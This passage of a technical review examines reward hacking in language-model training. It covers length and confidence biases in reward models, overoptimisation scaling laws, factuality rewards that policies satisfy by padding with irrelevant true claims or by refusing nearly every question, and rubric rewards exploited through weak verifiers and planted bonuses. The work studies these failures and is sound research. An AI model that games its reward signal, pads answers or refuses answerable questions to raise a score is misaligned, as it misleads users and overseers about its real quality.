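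Across all the answers in RewardBench 2, the newer models still show a positive correlation between length and reward, between 0.27 and 0.47. This is compatible with the penalty, because a correlation across prompts is a poor measure of the incentive to write longer answers. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt, so a reward model may score every answer higher on some topics, and those topics may call for longer answers. A policy can't choose its prompt, so it gains from length only if longer answers to the *same* prompt score higher. When Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation was 0.32 across prompts and 0.10 within them. For the AllenAI model, the correlation within prompts was slightly negative.

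The bias toward confidence is large in all four newer models. In most tests, adding a hedge to a wrong answer lowered its score, when it should have raised it for at least acknowledging doubt. On one set of mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer above the unhedged one only 0.7% of the time. The one exception was the AllenAI model, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time on a dataset of plausible wrong answers. A policy trained against most of these models would therefore have an incentive to sound certain whether or not it was right.

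Agreement with the user is harder to classify as an error, because users are often right. When the user suggested the correct answer, the AllenAI model favoured it 99.6% of the time, but it also favoured 58.3% of wrong suggestions. DeBERTa agreed with right and wrong suggestions about equally often. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length, hedging and position by removing a simple pattern from the reward models' internal activations, but when they applied the same method to agreement, the models also became less likely to accept correct suggestions.

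The other two biases less clearly reward producing more of something. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between the four positions in multiple-choice questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions ranged from 0.8 to 27.7 points, depending on the reward model and dataset. But the prompt sets the order of the options, so a policy could exploit this bias only by favouring options in a particular position.

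For style, Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The average size of the correlation was about 0.1, but answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B scored higher under all five reward models, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. They interpret this as the reward models rewarding a familiar style. Unlike their tests of length and hedging, this one didn't hold the content fixed, so answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B may also have been better.

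Fein and colleagues trained no policies, so their audit is evidence of incentives only.

### What happens to answers during training

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against reward models for each of three datasets. They used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which was then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for such training. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

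To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, they grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in ranges of 20 tokens. They then calculated the average gain in reward within the groups and divided it by the total gain. If training had only made answers longer, without changing the reward for answers of a given length, the result would be zero.

On WebGPT, 0.02 of the total gain of 0.82, or 2%, occurred within groups. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is less certain than it looks, because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few groups contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the WebGPT share was 15%. The Stack figure may overstate the role of features other than length, because the starting answers were already close to the maximum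 length and could not get much longer.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length:

> reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens, where L is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with the starting model's.

| Method | WebGPT (% wins) | Stack (% wins) | RLCD (% wins) |
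| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with the reward model | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| PPO with the length formula | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53 | 58 | 51 |
| Longest of 8 answers from the starting model | 48 | 57 | 52 |

The length formula did about as well as the reward models, which suggests that the reward models contributed little beyond length. The WebGPT results don't fully support the explanation that annotators simply liked long answers. The policy trained on the formula wrote 118 tokens on average and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. A crude proxy may therefore have improved the answers because the penalty limited how far the policy could pursue it.

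Zhang and colleagues observed a similar shift toward formatting in newer models. They first used best-of-n with Llama 3 8B and a reward model injected with preference pairs that favored lists and bold text. As n increased, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model that had received no injected pairs. Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the model already writes, which limits the shift.

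Training moved the output further. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) adjusts the policy using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold text, and ranked the answers using the reward model with both injected preferences. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers before training began. In the iterative version, they split the same number of prompts into three rounds, and the latest policy wrote new answers in each round.

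| Policy | Answers with bold text (%) | Answers with lists (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | School mathematics (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |

The iterative method amplified bold text much more than the offline one. If 1 in 250 answers contains bold text, a group of five will rarely include any. As the policy uses bold text more often, more groups of new answers include it, which gives the reward model more opportunities to select it.

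The table shows a clear shift in format but not a general loss of quality. Iterative DPO more than tripled the length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval's estimate of how often a model's answers would win if both sides were equally long. Mathematics scores rose slightly with both kinds of DPO and fell with PPO. Some of the increase in win rate may come from formatting, because the judge was GPT-4 and the correction for length doesn't cover bold text or lists.

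### When is a longer answer a better one?

Longer answers can contain more information, and lists can make them easier to follow. If raters prefer longer answers because they are more complete, a good reward model should score them higher. Growth in length during training is equally ambiguous, since 59 tokens may have been too short for the dialogues in RLCD. Treating all length as suspect is also risky, because the audit by Fein and colleagues found that reward models built to avoid length bias could favour a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

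A correlation between length and reward therefore can't establish reward hacking. Sorting answers by length separates the reward gained by writing longer answers from the reward gained in other ways, but that doesn't establish it either. Some of the reward for longer answers may come from useful information, and some of the remaining reward may come from other surface features, such as bold text.

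Experiments that hold an answer's content fixed can show whether a feature raises the reward by itself or because it comes with better information. If a reward model scores the same answer higher after someone adds a confident opening, the extra reward can't come from better information. A further test compares a correct answer without the feature to an incorrect answer with it, to see whether the feature can outweigh correctness. This works best for questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues note that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where much of the useful extra length would be.

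Another approach is to remove the correlation between length and preference from the training data and see whether the policy gets worse. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until, for each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, this reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09. The new policy wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 for the ordinary one. The simulated annotators preferred the new policy's answers 57% of the time, so the extra length on Stack was evidently unnecessary.

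The results on the other datasets were less clear. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Length may have carried real information about quality, or too little data may have remained for the reward model to learn anything else. On RLCD, the reward model still gave longer outputs higher rewards after balancing (correlation 0.62), and the policy trained with it won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary policy. Balancing the lengths in the data doesn't always remove a reward model's length bias, perhaps because other features that correlate with length remain.

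### How far can optimisation go before quality falls?

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation without singling out any feature. Their formulas for the gold score are d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning. The score rises faster when a is larger and stops rising sooner when b is larger. The starting policy scores zero, and the peak is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

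After the peak, the gold score falls but stays above its starting value of zero for some time. Under best-of-n it returns to zero at d = a/b, twice the distance of the peak, so the KL distance is four times as large. Under reinforcement learning it returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL distance is e² ≈ 7.4 times as large as at the peak. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at a KL distance of 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws, and returns to zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million. Best-of-n with a few hundred draws might therefore pass the peak but would be unlikely to do worse than the starting model.

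Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope is infinite there. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL distance than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

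Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data helped substantially, but repeating data four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from optimisation. It reached its peak at almost the same KL distance, although a more capable policy was expected to exploit the reward model sooner.

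*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to direct methods such as DPO. The reinforcement-learning formula described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers, although a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. Smaller models, and models with a tighter limit on KL distance, relied more on simple features such as length. A strong KL penalty may therefore reduce how much the policy changes overall while increasing the share of that change that comes from length.

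The effect of the amount of data was less clear in Gao and colleagues' results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes an upper limit on the average gain in true reward:

> gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, K is the permitted KL distance, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M limits the gain because M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers, and a policy can do no better than choose the best relevant answer among them. The highest of many normally distributed values increases very slowly with their number. With p = 1 and no limit on K, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9σ, and a million allow up to 5.4σ, only 38% more. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further from the starting policy can't raise this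 limit, even if the proxy reward keeps rising.

The paper tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score under best-of-n, but log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form of the relationship remains uncertain. The experiments used neither human judges nor trained policies. The theory also assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, so that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models generalise to new answers by relying on features that the answers share, which can include length and formatting as well as accuracy.

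## What do models learn when the reward counts factual claims?

Length and bold text are poor indicators of whether an answer is right. Several research groups have therefore rewarded models for factual claims that a search can confirm, which is closer to what people want. These rewards count true claims but omit other qualities, such as whether the claims answer the question and tell the reader anything new.

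### How claims are counted

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits an answer into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each fact against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is *factual precision*, the fraction of facts that the source supports. It excludes prompts the model declines to answer.

Rewarding precision alone can favour saying little, because an extra claim raises expected precision only if its chance of being true is higher than the current precision. Suppose a model is 99% sure of one fact about a person and 60% sure of each of ten others. If it states only the first, its expected precision is 99%. If it states all eleven, its expected precision falls to about 64%. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score higher by writing fewer facts or abstaining more often. They also found more errors later in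 answers, so stopping early would tend to raise precision too.

In their first evaluation, people checked the facts in biographies and could mark a fact as irrelevant. The checkers marked roughly a tenth to a sixth of the facts as irrelevant, depending on the model, and these facts counted against the model. (ChatGPT's score of 58.3% is 50.0/(50.0 + 27.5 + 8.3), using the percentages for supported, unsupported and irrelevant facts.) The automated version checks only whether each fact is true, so a true but irrelevant fact can raise the score.

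Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VeriScore*, extract only verifiable claims, ignoring advice, opinions and fiction, and check them with Google Search. An earlier metric, SAFE, had included a relevance check, but they dropped it because it was slow and expensive and also removed verifiable claims. To keep very short answers from winning, VeriScore combines precision with a measure of how much the answer covers:

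> P = S/T
>
> R = min(S/K, 1)
>
> F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

Here S is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and K is the number of claims expected in a complete answer. Song and colleagues set K to the median across all the models they tested.

As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). An extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is above S/(T + K), which is half the current score. With 6 of 10 claims supported and K = 20, the score is 0.4, so adding any claim with more than a 20% chance of being true raises the expected score. If the score were precision alone, the chance would have to be above 60%. F1@K therefore rewards guessing until the answer has K supported claims, after which the score depends only on precision.

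A large K can keep this incentive in place even in long answers. *FactAlign* (2024) set K = 100 in its main metric and asked models for as many details and examples as possible. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retrained a small model with the FactAlign method, which uses the same score to label answers as desirable or undesirable. Claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and the score fell. However, this run left out the general-purpose data that the original method mixes in. The checkpoint that FactAlign's developers released was trained with the same incentive to guess, but it made about as many claims as its base model, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones.

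F1@K is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) adopted it as a primary metric, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims.

### Obvious and repeated facts

A model can also raise its precision by adding claims that are almost certain to be true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, tested this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on two kinds of bad biography, one made up of uninformative statements and the other repeating easy facts in different words. The model's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, compared with 83.0% for the uninformative ones and 78.0% for the repetitive ones. Even the much weaker GPT-2 reached 82.2% with uninformative text.

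In another test, they took the supported facts from ordinary biographies, made each one false with a probability of one half, and added sentences from the fine-tuned models. With enough added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

Their remedy, Core, selects which claims to check after the answer has been split into claims. It gives each claim a weight of −log p, where p is the claim's estimated probability given obvious statements such as "this person exists". A claim that follows from such statements gets a weight near zero. Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another, so a model can't get credit for ten paraphrases of one fact. With Core, the ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the uninformative ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%.

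Surprising facts about the wrong subject can still pass this filter, so Jiang and colleagues also offer a relevance check that gives off-topic claims zero weight. Their experiments demonstrate a weakness in the metric, but the researchers deliberately taught the models to write bad biographies, so the results don't show that a model trained to maximise precision would learn to write them on its own.

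### Taking a factuality reward apart

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on a reward designed to prevent both short answers and padding. Amatya and colleagues call the method FactGRPO. An answer in the wrong format gets −1, and any other answer gets:

> reward = S/(1 + T) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · J

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, J is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The main published model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1.

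For an answer with 6 of 10 claims supported, the first term of the reward is 6/11 = 0.55. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises this to 16/21 = 0.76. The padding might make the judge reject the answer, but that would subtract at most 0.1 from the reward, so the policy would still gain about 0.12.

The relevance term discourages padding more effectively when the answer is already long and accurate. If 29 of 40 claims are supported, which is about average for the published model, adding ten irrelevant claims raises the first term by only 0.06. The incentive to pad is therefore strongest when the model knows little about the subject. An honest "I don't know" contains no claims, so its first term is zero.

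In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers then trained separate models with different combinations of the three reward terms to see how each term affected training. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, judged how often each model's answers were better than the base model's.

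| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision (%) | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0 | 45.7 |

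The precision reward didn't reduce the number of supported claims, although Chen and colleagues had warned that precision favours short answers. General statements that are easy to get right raise both precision and the number of supported claims, so padding an answer with them can raise the reward as much as shortening it. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model trained for precision and detail had added more general, less relevant facts.

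With the weight on detail (λ) set to 0, the models trained with and without the relevance term made almost the same number of supported claims, but their win rates differed by 11 points. The number of claims alone therefore can't explain the loss of quality. With the relevance term, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 increased supported claims from 29.0 to 44.2 and reduced the win rate from 54.4% to 45.7%.

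This is good evidence that training caused the shift, because the models differ only in their reward and a separate judge rated the results. However, Chen and colleagues didn't report how many claims were irrelevant and had no human ratings. Every trained model also made fewer unsupported claims than the base model, which is an important improvement.

### An independent reproduction

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce FactGRPO and four other methods. They followed each method's original setup as closely as they could, but could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on biographies, fact-seeking instructions and two sets of short questions. They found only two significant gains over the untrained model, both after filtering out irrelevant claims. One was a gain of 0.017 in F1@K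 for FactGRPO on biographies, which was no longer significant when they updated K. The other was an artefact of one-word answers.

A language model did the filtering. This table gives VeriScore precision before and after:

| Method | Biographies (%) | Biographies, filtered (%) | Instructions (%) | Instructions, filtered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 35.1 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
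| FLAME | 33.8 | 29.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 28.4 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 30.1 | 62.4 | 47.1 |
| FAITH | 37.4 | 37.2 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

Excluding FAITH, whose answers were extremely short, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on instructions. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 claims by hand. Their shared judgments confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim as relevant but only 55% of its decisions to remove one as irrelevant, so the measured falls in precision are upper bounds. They also confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore had accepted as supported. Most of the credited claims therefore had support, and verifier failure is not the main problem here.

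Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and described this as reward hacking. But that rate was at the low end for methods that wrote long answers, which ranged up to 46%. The filter also removed a similar share of supported claims per biography from the base model (1.4 of 12.0, or 12%) and FactGRPO (1.1 of 10.1, or 11%). On instructions, it removed 20% of the base model's supported claims and 25% of FactGRPO's. This difference is in the expected direction, but the two models' filtered precision did not differ significantly.

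The FactGRPO runs were also too short to test the published method fairly. They lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. In the first run, which left out the relevance term, the average reward was 0.704 over the first 80 steps and 0.718 over the last 80, a negligible change given how much the reward varied between batches. A second run with the full reward gave similar results.

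Supported claims fell from 12.0 to 10.1 per biography, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported an increase. Most of the fall came from the supervised training before reinforcement learning, which had already lowered the average to 10.3. That training also accounts for FactGRPO's loss of about 18 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Reinforcement learning barely changed either result, so neither can be evidence that the policy learned to exploit the reward.

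The reproduction gives stronger evidence about the incentive. Among FactGRPO's biographies, the average reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model from the first run wrote that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The first term of the reward was 0.93, far above the usual precision for a biography. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it wrote about the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. These are selected examples, but they fit the prediction that padding raises the reward most when the model has little information about the subject.

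Amatya and colleagues contacted the developers of all five methods about discrepancies between the methods' papers and the released materials. Only FAITH's developers had replied when Amatya and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Rewards for refusals and short answers

Other factuality rewards favour saying less. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, attribute many false statements to models' inability to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Their reward therefore gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, plus smaller terms for format and factual reasoning. If the chance of being correct is p, answering scores 3p − 1 points on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds.

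The refusal rate reached 97% to 100% in four of Amatya and colleagues' five training runs with this method. It stayed near 0.2% in the fifth, which began with a supervised stage and used the lower learning rate given in the paper. The incentive to refuse was the same in all five runs, so whether the policy learned to refuse depended on the starting point and the training settings.

The released KnowRL model refuses much more often than the model from this fifth run. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, it refused 93.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the model it started from. The accuracy metric ignores refusals, so reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% even though the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The number of wrong answers also fell, from about 440 to 33. Many users would welcome that trade, but the higher accuracy doesn't mean that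 the model knows more.

FAITH produced one-word answers. Supervised training on short reference answers had already cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, and it stayed at 3 after reinforcement learning, so the reward was probably not the main cause. The reward could still give an incomplete answer full credit, because FAITH trains its reward model to treat an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it. On biographies, FAITH had the highest precision of all the methods, but its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims.

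## What do models learn when the reward counts checklist items?

A search can confirm a factual claim, but it can't determine whether an answer covers the important risks of a drug or tells the patient when to see a doctor. Developers can reward such qualities with a rubric, which gives the policy the weighted share of the criteria that its answer meets:

> reward = (weight of the satisfied criteria) / (weight of all criteria)

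If a criterion describes something undesirable, Mahmoud and colleagues give credit when the answer avoids it.

Suppose the rubric for the warfarin question has four criteria. The answer should state that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (weight 5), tell the patient to ask their doctor (3), list three signs of internal bleeding (4), and contain no medical errors (1). The single checked sentence meets every criterion except the third and scores 9/13, or 0.69. A longer answer that adds the signs of bleeding and the false claim about food scores 12/13, or 0.92. A second false claim would not lower the score, because the answer has already lost the point for accuracy.

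*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents rubric-based rewards as a generalisation of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs software tests. This kind of reward is a rubric with one criterion. With several criteria and a language model as the verifier, developers can also train models on medical advice or creative writing, where no program can check the answer. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics also help where a program can check the answer, because checking the final result doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

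People or language models can write the criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, which covers 5,000 medical conversations, while language models wrote those for RubricHub, the training dataset in several of the experiments below. In a sample of 500 RubricHub prompts, the average rubric had about 26 criteria.

### False credit from a weak verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. They trained it twice in each domain, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. The outside judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the starting model's answers, the weak verifier credited 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria that most of these judges rejected. The figure for the strong verifier was about 5%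 in both domains.

To measure how training affected these errors, the researchers tested the policy every 25 steps and identified the criteria that the verifier credited but had not credited at the previous test. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. With the weak verifier, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weak verifier on medicine, showed about the same increase as the smaller policy.

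The exploitation rate can rise just because real improvement has slowed, even if false credits aren't becoming more common. When the policy learns to meet a criterion and keeps meeting it, that credit counts as new only once, while a false credit that comes and goes between tests counts as new each time it returns.

The rewards are easier to interpret. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the weak verifier's own score continued to rise. On HealthBench, the medical policy ended at 0.277 with the weak verifier and 0.316 with the strong one, so the weak verifier wasted much of the training. (With the weak verifier, the score fell by 0.015 from its peak. This is about a fifth of the earlier gain of 0.078, not the quarter that Mahmoud and colleagues report.)

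The exploitation rates for the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, are less certain because the panel may sometimes be wrong when the two disagree. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did.

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds of error:

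- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by giving two signs of bleeding when the criterion required three.
- In 34.6%, the verifier credited something that the answer only implied or didn't fully support.
- In 29.4%, the verifier accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

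Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of verifier errors by planting known ones. They trained Qwen3-4B on a rubric reward plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise, but rose to 47.4 without any bonus. This is strong evidence that the planted error caused the drop, although the model exploited the bonus in only six of the eight settings. In the other two, the rewarded feature may have been too rare in the model's answers for training to reinforce it.

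### An accurate verifier with an incomplete rubric

Effort substitution can occur even if the verifier makes no mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for it in the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The panel of three judges preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4% when judging without it. Individually, the judges preferred the starting model's answer on 68% to 73% of prompts.

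Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, repeated the medical training with the same starting model and dataset but a different verifier. They used GPT-5.4 as the judge, with the same instructions for judging without a rubric. This table gives the change in each rating from the starting model to the trained policy, on a scale of 1 to 7:

| Quality | Mahmoud and colleagues, RubricHub | Mahmoud and colleagues, HealthBench | Ryu and colleagues, RubricHub |
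| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 | +0.51 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 | −1.13 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 | −4.44 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 | −1.90 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 | −0.48 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 | −1.65 |

In the replication, the trained policy won only 3.1% of comparisons with the starting model. Its average answer grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. Asked whether allergies cause coughing, it gave an answer, signed off as "Qwen", and then wrote further answers to the same question, each with its own sign-off. The share of sentences that GPT-5.4 judged both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. Since the answers were almost four times as long, they contained roughly twice as much useful text, but also far more that was unnecessary or wrong.

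Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in what the criteria ask for. A rubric can list the facts, warnings and formatting that an answer should contain, but it is much harder to list every way in which an answer could mislead or ramble. They had a language model classify the criteria in their sample. Criteria that reward the presence of something held 90.2% of the weight, and those that require the absence of errors or other faults held 8.6%. (The rest fitted neither group.)

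During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given their weights, the first change added about 13 points to the rubric score and the second subtracted 0.2. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%. For criteria that require a specific medical statement, it rose from 21.1% to 33.7%. This pattern would be expected if optimisation favours whatever is easiest to produce.

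*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the incentive without training a policy. The researchers edited a starting model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them with a rubric reward. Naming a concrete item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so neither harmful edit had an effect distinguishable from noise.

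### Did the trained models become less accurate?

The fall in factual correctness is harder to interpret than the fall in conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. As the policy met more presence criteria, its answers contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that the answers contained more errors because they made more claims, with each claim about as reliable as before.

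This increase lowers the rating because the judges are instructed to score factual correctness by the number of false claims, with 7 for none, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and gets a 5, while an answer with 40 claims has four and gets a 3. This scale is reasonable, since one false claim can harm a patient however many true ones surround it. But the lower rating doesn't show that the policy stopped checking its claims, because a policy that wrote more and was just as careful would also get one.

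These correlations also don't prove that presence criteria caused the longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing it by changing the weights. When Ryu and colleagues raised the weights of absence criteria, the trained policy won 8.5% of comparisons with the starting model, up from 3.1% with the ordinary rubric. It won 4.3% when they added two general criteria, which required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. It won 68.0% when the reward also included the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct.

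The imbalance in weights is therefore probably not the whole explanation. A more likely problem is that each criterion is all-or-nothing. In the sample that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, the starting model met only 36% of the criteria requiring correctness, so it usually had no credit for correctness to lose. Once a response fails such a criterion, a second error doesn't lower the reward further, whatever the criterion's weight. If the reward depended on every sentence, each bad one would lower it, so the policy would score higher by leaving it out.

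### Do judges without a rubric prefer short answers?

The judges' instructions gave them reasons to favour the starting model. Conciseness was one of the five qualities they rated, and they were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The 78.4% preference for the starting model therefore reflects the view of quality in those instructions. Many patients may share that view, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't ask any patients.

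Different instructions for comparing answers can reverse the result. Ryu and colleagues trained one policy with a reward that included criteria for common faults, written before training. Its answers were 2.8 times as long as the starting model's. It won 20.7% of comparisons under the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, but 88.6% under those from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). Ryu and colleagues didn't repeat this test with the policy trained on the ordinary rubric, so that policy might have done much better than 3.1% under the other instructions.

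Apart from their instructions, the judges probably have no strong bias against long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites several earlier findings that GPT-4 favoured longer answers when quality was comparable. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the five judges it tested favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias close to zero for all 21 judges on one benchmark, but warns against generalising from this result.

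Judges that use a rubric may not favour length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher because they met more criteria, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score. But when one model wrote answers about 2.3 times as long as another's, the two models' average scores were almost equal (0.868 and 0.875). A policy can therefore learn to write longer answers even if the verifier doesn't reward length itself. Poorly chosen criteria can also introduce bias. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), judges using generated rubrics generally became less accurate at picking the better of two answers when the worse one was longer or had more formatting.

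Testing a policy on criteria from outside its training is one way to avoid relying on a judge's general preferences. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with Qwen3-4B, using two sets of criteria from HealthBench. The average score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each conversation, which mostly measure coverage. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a second set, which physicians had agreed on and which measures whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. The fall occurred in all three training runs, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues trained each of their policies only once. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern.

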